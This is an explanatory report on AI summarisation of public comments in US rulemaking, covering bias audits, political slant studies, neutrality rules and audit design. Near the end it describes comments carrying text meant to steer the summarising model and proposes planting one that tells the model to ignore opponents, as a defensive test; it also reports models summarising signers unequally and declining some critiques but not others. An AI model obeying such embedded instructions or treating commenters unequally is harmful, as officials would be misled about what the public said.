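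Agencies could apply the same idea to comments, and Consult already works in batches. But each merging step can lose content, as happened with Consult's themes in Scotland. Order may also matter less for comments than for parliamentary speeches. The DeliberationBank study found no meaningful effect of order, perhaps because the opinions it used were much shorter than speeches.

Another remedy is to choose better sentences. In the later abstract, Mahajan reports building summaries of the same length from extracts of people's responses and testing them on responses not used to choose the extracts. Coverage improved on average and for the people with the lowest scores. This suggests that ISED could have covered more views without writing a longer summary. The result does not show that ministers would find a string of extracts more useful, and the extracts may have scored well partly because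 they share the public's wording. Adding a few well-chosen quotations to the official text might combine the advantages of both.

ISED itself looked for "meaningful minority opinions". On the advice of outside researchers, it refined the search by adding the task force's papers to the analysis. This might help to find uncommon views that experts share. It seems less likely to find views that the experts had not considered or would dismiss, such as the belief that no regulator can control technology companies.

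Mahajan has also released a free tool that shows officials which groups a draft summary covers badly, so that they can revise it and check again. Nobody has yet reported whether summaries get better when officials use it. Officials could raise a group's coverage score by adding a sentence that has the right vocabulary but little content. For example, "Some respondents raised issues of trust and oversight" might score well for people who distrust oversight, but a minister reading it would not learn what they think. An agency could guard against this by showing the draft to a few people from each group and asking whether it includes their view.

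It is still unclear whether people would write better summaries than models do, because none of these studies compared the two using the same material. The closest evidence comes from the British Transport Department, which compared the themes its tool found with those people found, but did not compare finished summaries. A direct test would give officials and a model the same 1,000 responses and the same word limit. The people who sent the responses would then rate both summaries without knowing which one the model wrote. Researchers would need to report the ratings from people with rare views separately, because an average over all 1,000 would hide them.

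## Do models treat all commenters and political views alike?

Mahajan's audit compared people who had written different things, so their scores reflected what they wrote and how they wrote it. Researchers can use a counterfactual test to find out whether a commenter's identity also matters. They keep the text of a comment fixed, change only the signer's name or job, and compare the summaries. If a model's summaries consistently differ when a street vendor signs instead of a financial analyst, the signature must be the cause.

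### The same comment with 32 signatures

Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, ran this test on 182 real comments, 102 from an Interior Department docket on environmental reviews and 80 from an EPA docket on repealing greenhouse gas standards for power plants. They removed any clues to who had written each comment, then added an opening sentence with a name and a job, and a signature at the end. They used 16 names that suggested a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, and paired each name with two jobs, financial analyst and street vendor, to make 32 identities. The two jobs differ greatly in prestige, and neither is obviously connected to environmental rules.

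Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta summarised every signed version and one with no signature. Federal agencies can use these models through a service with FedRAMP authorisation, a government certification that covers security but not fairness. The models wrote over 106,000 summaries, including those from repeat runs and side experiments. The main comparison of identities used about 46,500 of them.

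Software measured how close each summary was in meaning to the original comment, using embeddings as Mahajan did. The researchers then subtracted the score of the unsigned version:

change = similarity(signed summary, comment) − similarity(unsigned summary, comment)

Suppose the unsigned summary scores 0.78, the analyst's 0.75 and the vendor's 0.74. The changes from the unsigned score are −0.03 and −0.04, so the gap between the two jobs is 0.01. The researchers compared tone, length and reading level in the same way.

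| Measure | Average for all summaries | Difference when a street vendor signed instead of an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the comment (at most 1) | 0.768 | −0.010 |
| Tone (−1 is negative, 1 is positive) | −0.249 | +0.028 |
| Length, as a share of the comment | 55% | −0.3 points |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 18.3 | −0.7 |

Only the commenter's job had a consistent effect on the summaries. In all eight models, summaries were less similar to the comment when a street vendor signed it. This gap was largest for Anthropic's Claude models (about 0.013) and smallest for Google's Gemini models (about 0.009). The differences in similarity and reading level also appeared in both dockets and with two other prompts, while the differences in tone and length depended on the prompt.

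Kim and colleagues also report that the effect was identical across names, but their check could not have shown otherwise. Each name appeared equally often with each job, so the average gap between jobs would be the same regardless of how the analysis handled names. When they tested directly for differences by race, they found that the gap did vary, though they treat this result as exploratory.

Gender made no detectable difference. Race had small effects on tone and length, but these disappeared with other prompts. The average gap in similarity between White and Asian names was 0.015, larger than the gap between the jobs. But scores varied so much between names within each group that the researchers could not attribute this gap to race. With only four names per racial group, they could easily have missed a real difference. In their pilot study, which used many more names but only four comments,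 one model's summaries changed more for Black names than for White ones, and another's changed less.

The researchers also added spelling and grammar mistakes to 94 of the less well-written comments, about two per 100 words. The mistakes had almost no effect on the summaries, which is reassuring for people who write in a hurry or in a second language. Summaries were closer to the original when the comment was well argued and organised, perhaps because a clear argument is easier to summarise.

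### Could the difference mislead an official?

The average difference is too small to mislead anyone. The signer's job accounted for about 0.7% of the variation in similarity that the other factors left unexplained, below the usual threshold for a "small" effect. In one example, similarity fell by 0.033 when "Blanca Rodriguez", a street vendor, signed a comment. That drop is three times the average gap between the jobs, yet both summaries included the point that an Evangelical Christian saw protection from pollution as a "pro-life" issue.

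Part of the gap may come from the job title itself. The summary in that example calls the writer a "street vendor", words that do not appear in the comment the software compared it with. Kim and colleagues do not describe removing job titles before scoring. "Financial analyst" may be closer in meaning to a text about regulation than "street vendor". Adding any name and job lowered similarity by nearly 0.04 on average, which fits this explanation.

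For reading level, we can calculate how much the title matters. The standard formula adds 11.8 grades for each extra syllable per word. "Financial analyst" has six syllables and "street vendor" has three. In a 50-word summary that mentions the job once, the choice of title alone therefore changes the grade by:

11.8 × (6 − 3) / 50 ≈ 0.7

This equals the entire average gap, but it would be half the gap in a 100-word summary. The job title might also help explain why the gap was wider for badly written comments. Most of the less substantive comments in the sample were short, and two words count for more in a short summary.

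But a small average gap can hide a few serious failures. In the paper's most extreme example, similarity fell by 0.71. If one in every 70 of the street vendors' summaries lost that much similarity and the rest lost none, the average gap would be about 0.01. An official who relied on one of the failed summaries would have been badly misled.

That example is doubtful evidence of bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised a text signed by "Mary Miller, a street vendor" by reporting that she had given her name and job and that "No further substantive feedback was provided". Kim and colleagues present this as a case of a model dismissing substantive content because of the signer's job. But the text was a copy of a Federal Register notice from the EPA about chemicals, so the model had some reason to think it contained no feedback from Miller. The paper compares this summary with the unsigned version, and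 that comparison doesn't show what the model would have written if a financial analyst had signed the text.

A better test would count how often a specific fact or request disappeared from the street vendor's summary but stayed in the analyst's, and people would need to check a sample of the results. The test should also include newer models. The researchers excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and had no access to the tools agencies have built for themselves.

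In the meantime, an agency could remove commenters' names and jobs before a model summarises the comments. The agency should keep them in a separate field, because a job can be relevant, as when a street vendor comments on food-stall licences.

### An earlier study with harsher results

A 2025 workshop paper, *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, reached a much more alarming conclusion. It also had models summarise identical comments with and without information about the commenter, but it varied age, gender, education, political affiliation and location. It reports that the summaries used gendered phrases such as "She urges" only for women, replaced some people's terms with weaker ones, and framed comments differently depending on the person's politics. The models averaged below 0.5 on the paper's Democratic Representation Index, where 1 means that demographic information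 has no effect. The paper interprets this as citizens' voices being represented "at less than half of parity".

The two studies may disagree mainly because they measured different things. Using "she" for a woman and "he" for a man barely affects a summary's similarity, length or reading level, and does no obvious harm if the argument is the same. Political affiliation may have an effect that Kim and colleagues could not have found, since none of their signatures mentioned a party. It might be reasonable to interpret the same sentence differently depending on whether a Democrat or a Republican wrote it, but a model that did this would be presenting an assumption as the commenter's view.

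The later study is stronger evidence on gender because its researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance and reported the size of each effect, whereas the workshop paper describes its results as coming from "initial testing". An index score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of a person's argument was lost, because the score depends on how the paper combines its measures. The workshop paper still gives agencies a good reason to test political labels, and that reason is harder to dismiss than the overall score.

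### Political slant in summaries

Models may also treat political views unequally when nobody mentions a party. In the European Parliament study, most models included more of what left-of-centre members said. One small model, Phi-4, at first left out so many speakers that differences between parties did not show up. Cunningham and colleagues could measure the gap only after they had made the model summarise in stages. An agency that fixes one fault in its summaries should therefore test again for others.

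More evidence comes from news. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used the AI features of three web browsers to collect 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles. The articles came from five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning American outlets. A language model rated the slant of each article and each summary.

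The browsers' summaries were less slanted than the original for about 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, and they were neutral for 95% of neutral articles. They were about equally accurate for left- and right-leaning outlets. But the browsers treated the parties differently, making the stance more neutral for 41.2% of articles that favoured Republicans and only 22.6% of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were 34.9% and 33.3%. The gap for Republicans appeared in all three browsers and was widest in Microsoft Edge (53% against 24%).

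Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles may express these stances in different ways. For example, an article might be hostile because it reports a politician's criminal conviction, which an accurate summary has to include, while a friendly article might rely on admiring adjectives, which a summary can drop. This is plausible, and a counterfactual test could check it by swapping the parties in otherwise identical articles.

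Toning down anger is also less desirable in public comments than in news. The browsers reduced the anger in 56% of angry articles. If a model did the same to the comments in a docket, officials could underestimate how strongly people felt. If it did so more for one side, that side would seem to care less.

Other studies do not all find the same lean. In *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025) examined summaries of 20,344 articles on five disputed issues, including abortion and immigration, and found a consistent pro-Democratic lean, strongest on gun control and healthcare. However, they tested models from before the 2024 election. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 openly available models combine left, centre and right-leaning articles about the same event. The models gave too much space to partisan content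 and too little to centrist content, and the side they favoured varied by model. Medium-sized models were generally fairer than the largest ones, so an agency cannot assume that a larger model will be more balanced.

Huang and colleagues used several definitions of fairness, which can conflict. One requires a summary to give each political position equal space, and another requires space in proportion to each position's share of the source material. If 900 commenters oppose a rule and 100 support it, the supporters would get half the summary under a simple version of the first definition and a tenth under the second.

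### How AI companies measure even-handedness

AI companies' published tests mostly cover how models answer political questions and write political arguments, so the tests are more relevant to tools that write comments than to tools that summarise them.

In October 2025 OpenAI described a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from neutral to strongly partisan. A model graded the answers for five faults: expressing personal political opinions, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. But that figure covers all replies, most of which have nothing to do with politics, so it is weak evidence about the political ones.

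Anthropic published a different test the following month. It gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and counts the model as even-handed if it helps equally with both. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. When Meta released Llama 4 that April, it compared how often models gave answers with a strong political lean. The New Republic, in an article critical of Meta, reports that the company described its model's lean as "comparable to Grok", Elon Musk's chatbot, which doesn't show how far either model leans.

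An outside test by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, produced much lower scores. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also used pairs of requests, but compared the wording of the answers as well as the help given. When asked to criticise Christianity, a leading model listed ten kinds of harm. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws and movements instead. A grader scored each pair for differences in tone, caveats and standards of proof. On this measure of consistency, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 47.4%, the highest of the commercial models.

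These scores can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because the models and graders were different. Still, a model could do well on Anthropic's test and badly on this one if it wrote two equally thorough essays but put more caveats in one. A citizen who asked for a comment on gun control might then get a weaker one than a neighbour with the opposing view, and neither would know unless they compared their comments.

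Choosing the pairs also requires judging which subjects deserve equal treatment. Phan and colleagues match socialism with capitalism and Obama with Reagan. An honest critic might have more to say against one member of a pair than the other, and the test would count that as bias. However, some of the imbalance is clearly avoidable. After training on about 1,000 prompts, a small model's score for consistent wording rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. The training used the same list of manipulative techniques as the test, which probably helped.

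### What political questionnaires can predict

Many claims that AI leans left come from giving models political questionnaires. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) gave models three of these, ten times each. On average, chatbots scored left of centre on both economic and social questions. Base models, which have not had the training that turns them into chatbots, scored near the centre. Three other methods found a very mild left lean in the base models. The paper suggests the questionnaires may have missed it because these models often answer incoherently.

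Scores also depend on how researchers ask the questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that the questionnaire's language, the wording of the instructions and the answer format could change a model's measured political position. The economic score was especially unstable, partly because it came from only 18 questions. Telling a model to adopt a political role changed how it classified texts in sensitive tasks, so a model's politics may affect practical work. But the study found no simple link between a model's questionnaire score and the harm it might do.

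An agency should therefore not use questionnaires to choose a model for summarising comments. Picking answers on a questionnaire is a different task from summarising what someone else wrote. A model whose answers favour gun control might still report gun owners' comments fully, and one whose answers place it in the centre might leave them out. The studies of parliamentary debates and news are better evidence because they examined summaries, although none of them used comments on regulations. DOCKETBench did use such comments, but to test how well models predict them.

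### The US rules on neutral models

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the second, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to ask sellers for documents such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses. Neither the order nor the budget office's instructions require a model to reach a particular score on any test.

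The government has a reasonable case for caring whether models treat political views alike, because commenters can't choose the model that summarises their comments for an agency. They can switch chatbots if they dislike one's politics. The order cites an image generator that inaccurately changed the race or sex of historical figures, including America's founders.

Critics mainly object that the order favors one political side. It gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its example of an ideological dogma and none from the right. Critics also fear that companies will adjust their models to please whoever is in power, since a company that loses a contract for breaking the rule may have to pay for its model's removal. The New Republic describes the standard as the administration's own test of neutrality and treats Meta's boast about Llama 4 as an early sign of companies giving in. A later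 president could use the same power against different ideas.

The order also has a gap for public comments, because its neutrality principle concerns what developers intend. Microsoft probably did not intend Phi-4 to leave out more of what right-of-centre politicians said, so a model with that fault could still comply. The order might even discourage some fixes. Training a model to summarise street vendors' comments as carefully as financial analysts' would make it more neutral, but a developer might worry that an official would call the training a diversity measure.

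## What should these systems be required to do?

The Office of Management and Budget's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) carries out the order on neutral models and covers almost any language model a federal agency buys, however the agency plans to use it. But a person who asks for help with a comment wants an advocate, and a legislator who asks for a draft may want a partisan law. Only a system that reads comments for an agency has to serve people on every side, so the three uses need different requirements.

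Suppose an agency proposes that small passenger boats keep the engine-room hatch locked whenever passengers are aboard, so that children can't reach the machinery. It receives 1,000 comments. Of these, 900 come from one campaign and argue that locks will prevent injuries to children. A model has reworded them so that no two look alike. Another 90 people write their own letters against the rule, arguing that locks cost too much, that crews will lose the keys, and that nobody has reported an injury of this kind. The last ten comments come from people who run small boats, and they raise a problem the agency had not thought of. On their boats, the fuel shutoff valve is under the hatch, so a crew member who has to look for a key can't quickly stop a fire.

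### A tool for commenters

A tool that helps one of those boat operators should state the operator's position as strongly as the operator holds it, and give the operator's reasons. It may suggest other reasons but should use only those the operator agrees with. Every personal experience in the comment must come from the operator. The tool could ask whether anyone has ever needed to reach the valve in a hurry, but it must not invent an incident if no one has. The Brookings essay notes that personal stories can reveal problems an agency did not anticipate, but that changing a rule because of made-up facts would be a step backward.

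In research on "pluralistic alignment", the study of how AI should handle disagreement between people, a model with this kind of fidelity is called "steerable". *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a model that can faithfully reflect a perspective someone gives it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of a question about whether a city should expand car-free streets. If the user tells the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, the answer should follow that priority coherently but does not have to cover the other views. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad labels can reduce people to stereotypes, so the tool should ask this operator what they think instead of guessing what boat operators usually think.

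The tool therefore doesn't have to present both sides within a comment. The operator chose the tool, can correct it, and is sending one side of an argument that others are free to answer. A comment that gave half its space to the campaign's case would serve the operator badly. But the tool must help people on both sides equally well, so a supporter of the locks should get as strong a draft as the operator does.

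Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. A system with "reflective neutrality" shares each user's leanings, while one with "uniform neutrality" gives similar answers whatever it knows about the user. They rate reflective neutrality high on user control and low on fairness, and uniform neutrality low on control and high on fairness. A tool that helps people write comments mostly needs reflective neutrality, while a tool that reads comments for an agency needs uniform neutrality.

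A tool that helps people write comments should also tell them when an objection has nothing to do with the rule, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests. That advice is harder to trust if the agency runs the tool, since the agency may prefer mild comments. The article therefore proposes requiring agencies' tools to present credible alternatives to a proposal, with the strongest arguments for them, and letting people sue if a tool does not.

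### A tool for drafters

Suppose the agency accepts the operators' point and tells a model to "let the crew open the hatch quickly in an emergency". The draft should do that and leave the rest of the rule alone. The model should also list the choices the instruction leaves open, such as how quickly the hatch must open, whether a childproof latch could replace the lock, and whether the change covers every boat or only those with a valve under the hatch. It can propose an answer to each, as long as it marks the answer as a proposal. The list should start with the choices that change what people must do, so that these don't get lost among trivial ones.

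A drafting tool doesn't have to add balance to the policy it is given, although one that a legislature provides should work equally well for every party. But no drafting tool may make hidden policy choices. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* calls one form of this "values laundering", in which an AI system makes a choice between values look like a neutral technical one. The article argues that AI should instead show who gains and who loses under each option and leave the decision to democratic institutions.

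The Brookings essay compares AI drafting to an older dispute over whether contractors who write regulations are doing "inherently governmental" work. A list of open choices partly addresses that worry because officials have to make those choices themselves, but it doesn't help if they accept every suggestion without thinking.

### A tool for agencies

A system that reads comments for an agency has more to do:

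- **Faithfulness:** Every statement in its summary should match comments that an official can look up, and should give the right number and kind of senders.
- **Coverage:** Every distinct argument that could change the rule should appear, even if only one person made it.
- **Equal treatment:** The same comment should get the same handling whoever signed it.
- **Resistance to astroturfing:** A campaign can show how many people joined it, but rewording one argument 900 times should not make it count as 900 arguments.

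A comment may contain text meant to steer the model that reads it, so the system should treat everything in a comment as material to analyse and never as an instruction.

A system that summarizes public comments should treat commenters neutrally because they can neither choose nor correct it, and the law entitles all of them to consideration. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, add a reason from democratic theory. People are more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they had a real chance to influence it and can see the other side's reasons. If they can easily show that the summary was wrong, they have a reason to reject the decision.

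Lazar and Manuali also think a model should meet a higher standard than human summarisers, who can be held to account and whose biases tend to cancel out. It is doubtful that biases cancel out within one agency, where staff may well share a view of their own proposal. But if many agencies use the same model, its bias affects all their dockets in the same direction, which is a good reason to hold it to a higher standard.

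The budget office's memo makes an exception for partisan judgments that the user asks for. This makes sense when the user is a commenter who wants an argument, but it works badly when the user is an agency official reading comments. A model that gave the official a one-sided summary on request would not break this part of the rule, and the commenters it misrepresented might never see the request. Agencies therefore need a further rule that protects commenters from slanted instructions.

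### Three meanings of a neutral summary

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible, because the moderate position between two sides is itself a position and doing nothing favours whichever side is stronger. They still think it is worth trying to get closer to it, since neutrality, as the philosopher Joseph Raz put it, "can be a matter of degree". A requirement to be neutral therefore has to specify what the system should keep equal.

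For a summary, it could mean giving each side space in proportion to its numbers, giving each side equal space, or including every distinct argument once. Huang and colleagues used the first two definitions for news. The table shows how a 200-word summary of the boat docket would divide its space under each rule.

| Rule | 900 campaign copies | 90 letters against | 10 boat operators |
|---|---|---|---|
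| In proportion to numbers | 180 words | 18 words | 2 words |
| Equal space for each side | 100 words | 90 words | 10 words |
| Every argument once, at equal length | 40 words | 120 words | 40 words |

The middle row includes the operators among the opponents and divides the opponents' half of the space in proportion to their numbers. The bottom row divides the space among five arguments, three of which come from the 90 letters.

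A summary written **in proportion to numbers** would say that commenters overwhelmingly supported the locks to protect children, and that a few objected to the cost. Two words are not enough to explain the fuel valve, so the summary would omit the hazard.

There is still a case for telling officials about comment counts. The Center for Progressive Reform essay points out that the law invites "views" as well as data, and argues that people's preferences are often relevant to what an agency decides. Livermore, Eidelman and Grom (2018), in *Computationally Assisted Regulatory Participation*, distinguish a "haystack" problem, in which an agency fails to find the few valuable comments, from a "forest" problem, in which it misses the overall pattern. Courts already push agencies to find the valuable comments, but agencies have little reason to look for the pattern. Livermore and colleagues therefore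 want courts and the White House to encourage agencies to publish and consider general trends too.

But an agency does not have to give an argument more weight just because many people made it, as a legal guide from Cultural Heritage Partners (2026) explains. It is also unclear whose views should be counted. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks whether a system that aims for proportional representation should reflect local communities, experts or marginalised groups, and warns that copying the current spread of opinion can reproduce existing exclusions. An accurate total can also hide differences between groups, as Wu and Bodhwani show with a hypothetical model that gets the overall split right but reverses the views of two groups. Here, "90% of commenters support the locks" would be true even though the ten operators warned against them.

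A campaigner can exploit this rule by sending more copies. Another 9,000 copies would leave the other 100 commenters two words to share. If the agency recognised the campaign and counted it as a single comment, the campaign would get about two words, even if all 900 supporters were real people. That gives even an honest campaign a reason to disguise its letters.

**Equal space for each side.** This summary would give the case for protecting children as much space as the complaints about cost, keys and the lack of reported injuries. Its last ten words might be "Some operators say a locked hatch blocks the fuel shut-off." Both sides could see that the agency had heard their case, which is part of what Lazar and Manuali want from a summary. The drawback is false balance, since a weakly supported view can look as credible as a well-supported one. The rule also assumes there are only two sides.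 The operators may want to keep children out of the engine room as much as the campaign does, and be happy with a latch that adults can open without a key.

This rule rewards anyone who can create a side. If nobody opposed the locks, a company that wanted to stop the proposed regulation could win half the summary with a few dozen letters. A campaigner could crowd out the operators by sending 900 trivial objections, perhaps about the colour of the locks. The opponents would still have 100 words in total, but the operators' share of those would fall from ten words to one.

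**A summary could include every argument once.** The operators would then get 40 words, enough to explain where the valve is and suggest a latch. This approach fits American law best because agencies have to answer distinct arguments but need not reply to every comment. It is also close to what Sorensen and colleagues call "Overton pluralism", in which a response covers the whole range of reasonable answers. Lazar and Manuali cite evidence that models summarise frequent but uninformative points well and tend to miss rare, informative ones. Researchers have since measured omissions that fit this pattern. A missed point could be a brilliant idea, or a warning from a few people whom the policy would seriously harm.

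But the official would not learn from this summary that 900 people support the locks. The summary could also become very long, and somebody has to decide which arguments are distinct. A campaigner could use a model to split the danger to children into 20 arguments, such as burns, trapped fingers and noise. Unless the agency merged them, the campaign would have 20 of the 24 arguments in the summary.

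A better summary would stop using length to show support. It would state each argument once and put the numbers next to it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest something similar as a remedy for false balance. ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) advises agencies that group identical comments to include the copies in the total and, if they can, to report the number of copies separately. It takes no position on how much weight numbers deserve. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* would count form letters as a sign of how much the public cares, but not as independent technical evidence. For the boat docket, the result might be:

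> In 900 comments, apparently from one campaign, people supported the locks because they would keep children away from machinery. In 90 individual letters, people opposed the locks, arguing that they cost too much, that crews would lose the keys, and that nobody has reported an injury. In 10 comments, people who say they run small boats warned that a locked hatch would block the fuel shut-off valve, a possible hazard that has not yet been checked.

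An official who reads this learns about the valve and knows that the locks have organised support. Campaigners can still inflate the figure of 900, but that would not shorten the warning about the valve.

### Where the requirements conflict

A system that protects rare arguments also protects planted ones. A campaigner who wanted to delay the rule could invent 50 hazards, and if an engineer needed two hours to check each, the agency would spend 100 hours on them. In *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, the law professor Michael Herz is relaxed about fake comments because agencies should judge comments by their content. He argues that it is easy to fake a vote but "impossible to fake a useful comment", since made-up data only looks useful until someone checks it. The Brookings essay is less confident, because models make convincing false evidence easier to produce and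 agencies might respond by assuming that any comment could be fake.

How serious this is depends on what the comment claims. An inspector can open a hatch and see where the valve is, so it doesn't matter who reported it. But if an operator writes that a crew member once spent two minutes looking for a key while fuel leaked, the agency would have to confirm who sent the comment. The agency could first check the hazards that would do the most harm if real, though it would still waste time on some planted claims while some true ones waited.

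Identity checks would deter someone from inventing ten boat operators, but they might also deter a deckhand who knows about the valve and fears retaliation. The IBM Center for The Business of Government gives this risk as a reason to accept anonymous comments. ACUS allows for useful information submitted under a false name. If an agency relies on a comment that it knows is falsely attributed, it should publish an anonymised version and say so in the final rule. This works for a comment giving the valve's location, but not for the campaign's 900 names, which matter only as a count of real supporters.

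Removing names and jobs before a model reads the comments helps it treat senders equally, but it can also remove the reason to believe them. Herz accepts that some comments deserve more influence because the sender has especially useful knowledge. ACUS warns that false attribution does particular damage when a commenter claims to know a situation at first hand. These details can be kept in a separate field for officials, but that is harder when they are part of the comment itself, as in "I have run this ferry for twenty years, and the valve is under the hatch". Deleting the first half would make the comment less convincing and the summary less faithful. The system should keep it, and should treat the same claim of experience the same way whether it is signed Miller or Rodriguez.

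Openness can also conflict with resistance to manipulation. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* would have agencies disclose how much weight their software gives to different kinds of comment, but campaigners would then know what to send. Agencies should probably publish the weights anyway. A well-funded campaign can work out much of the system from past summaries, while an ordinary commenter who doesn't know the rules can't tell whether the agency followed them.

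## How can these systems be audited, and who can demand it?

An agency can publish rules for its comment-reading software, but someone still has to test whether the software follows them. The easiest test is whether a model can tell supporters from opponents. A model that does this well can still give officials a poor account of people's arguments.

### Four models sort the same comments

*When Models Disagree* compared four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium, on 1,260 comments about the 2016 staple-food rule. Each model labelled every comment as supporting or opposing the rule and named its main argument in one or two words. The researchers repeated this with five wordings of the instructions, then checked the stance labels against 150 comments they had classified themselves. The models' average accuracy on stance ranged from 93% to 96%, a difference of about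 four comments in 150, so an agency might conclude from these scores that any of the four was suitable.

But the models organised the arguments very differently. Mistral Medium sorted the comments into 137 themes on average, and GPT-5.4 into 237. The researchers grouped labels with similar meanings and counted how often the models chose the same group. In a second test, the models had to choose from 17 arguments that experts had listed after reading some of the comments.

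| How the four models labelled a comment | Free labels | Experts' list |
|---|---|---|
| All chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| They chose two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| They chose three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| They disagreed about support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

With the list, the models' themes matched the researchers' labels for 41% to 70% of the 150 comments. An agency that chose a model by its stance accuracy would have picked Mistral Medium, which had the highest stance accuracy in the first test but the lowest theme accuracy in the second.

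The 1.4% figure exaggerates the problem, because many of the disagreements were differences in wording. For one comment, the models' labels included "reduced access", "access exception", "access concerns" and "food access", and the researchers counted this among the deepest disagreements. An official would have learned much the same from any of these labels. The experts' list also has overlapping entries, such as "nutrition", "health" and "access to healthy food", and the models had to pick one even if a comment made several arguments. The British evaluations avoided this by allowing several themes per response and scoring the overlap with F1.

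The study also covers only one docket, and 475 of its comments were near-copies of nine form letters. The percentages count every copy, so a model's result on one popular letter could move its total by several points. Still, all four models worked from the same imperfect list, so the gap between 41% and 70% suggests the choice of model matters.

### Sending disagreements to human readers

The researchers propose using disagreements between models to decide which comments people should read. An agency would run several models, record which model produced each label, and send staff the comments on which the models differ. It would not settle the differences by majority vote, because a vote can hide a correct label. For example, if a shopkeeper complains that lettuce spoils before it sells, one model might label the comment "cost" and another "perishability", and both would be right.

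This saves little work if the models can generate their own labels, because staff would have to read nearly every comment. With the experts' list, the models' labels differed in some way on 883 of the 1,260 comments. If staff read only the comments with three or more themes or a disagreement about stance, they would read 266, about a fifth of the docket.

The study did not test whether those comments contained more mistakes than the rest. Models can agree and still be wrong. For example, all four might wrongly put a comment about butter under dairy, and nobody would then read it. Staff should therefore also read a random sample of the comments on which the models agree.

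### An audit an agency could run

If the agency with the proposal about engine-room hatches wants to audit its software, it should first write down what counts as failure. For example, the summary fails if it contains a statement that no comment supports or omits an argument that could change the rule. The agency should also decide what it will do after a failure, such as having staff read every comment. If it waits for the results before deciding these things, it will be tempted to report whichever measure looks best, often the one for stance.

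Next, staff should check what the software was able to read. In the staple-food docket, 13 attachments were scanned images, and the researchers' software extracted about 15 meaningless characters from each. The website blocked access to another eight. A model can't summarise attachments whose text it didn't receive, and a test that uses only the extracted text will not reveal that they are missing.

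Two people should then label a random sample of comments without seeing the model's answers. The size of the sample depends on how rare an error the agency wants to catch. If an error affects 1% of comments, a randomly chosen comment has a 99% chance of being free of it, and n comments have a chance of 0.99ⁿ of all being free of it. For a 95% chance of meeting the error at least once, that figure must be no more than 5%:

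n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

So the agency needs 299 comments. The same formula gives other sample sizes.

| Share of comments with the error | Sample for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of comments to check hardly changes with the size of the docket, as long as the docket is much larger than the sample. But the formula assumes the reader will recognise the error. If readers notice only two errors in three, the agency needs to check 448 comments instead of 299.

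Random sampling is a poor way to find an argument that only one or two people made. Staff would have had to read 179 of the 231 comments in that docket to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the two on butter. To test whether the tool finds rare arguments, the agency should plant some in a private copy of the docket. It could add 40 comments, each making an argument found in no other comment, such as the problem with the fuel valve. People who did not build the tool should write them. If 36 of the 40 arguments appear in the summary, the tool's true success rate for such arguments is probably between 76% and 97%.

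The same copy could include 200 reworded versions of one letter, which the software should report as one argument made in 200 comments. Another planted comment could contain an instruction to ignore everyone who opposes the locks, and this should not change the summary.

Planted comments may be easier to spot than real ones, so the agency should also use old dockets. Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* suggests that agencies could have a model summarise the comments from a past rulemaking and compare the result with their own analysis. They could also check whether its summary of a new docket includes comments that staff had independently judged significant. The agency should choose a past rule issued after the model's training ended. Otherwise the model may have seen the final rule, which shows which comments mattered.

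To test for equal treatment, the agency can run the counterfactual test with different names and jobs. It should also rerun the unchanged comments, first with the same model to see how much the results vary by chance, and then with a different model.

Each sentence of the summary should link to the comments behind it. A reviewer can open a few at random and check that they support the sentence and that the number of comments is right. This catches inventions and exaggerations. To find omissions, the reviewer picks comments at random and looks for their points in the summary. A coverage score can help the reviewer decide where to look first.

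Finally, the agency has to repeat the tests when the supplier updates the model or staff change the instructions. It should keep some planted comments secret from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the tool to pass only those.

If two people each label 299 comments at three minutes per comment, the labelling alone takes about 30 hours of work. At the same pace, one person could read all 1,000 comments about the hatches in 50 hours. For a docket of that size, the agency might do better to have someone read everything. The audit is more worthwhile for a docket with 100,000 comments, or for a tool that the agency will use on dozens of dockets.

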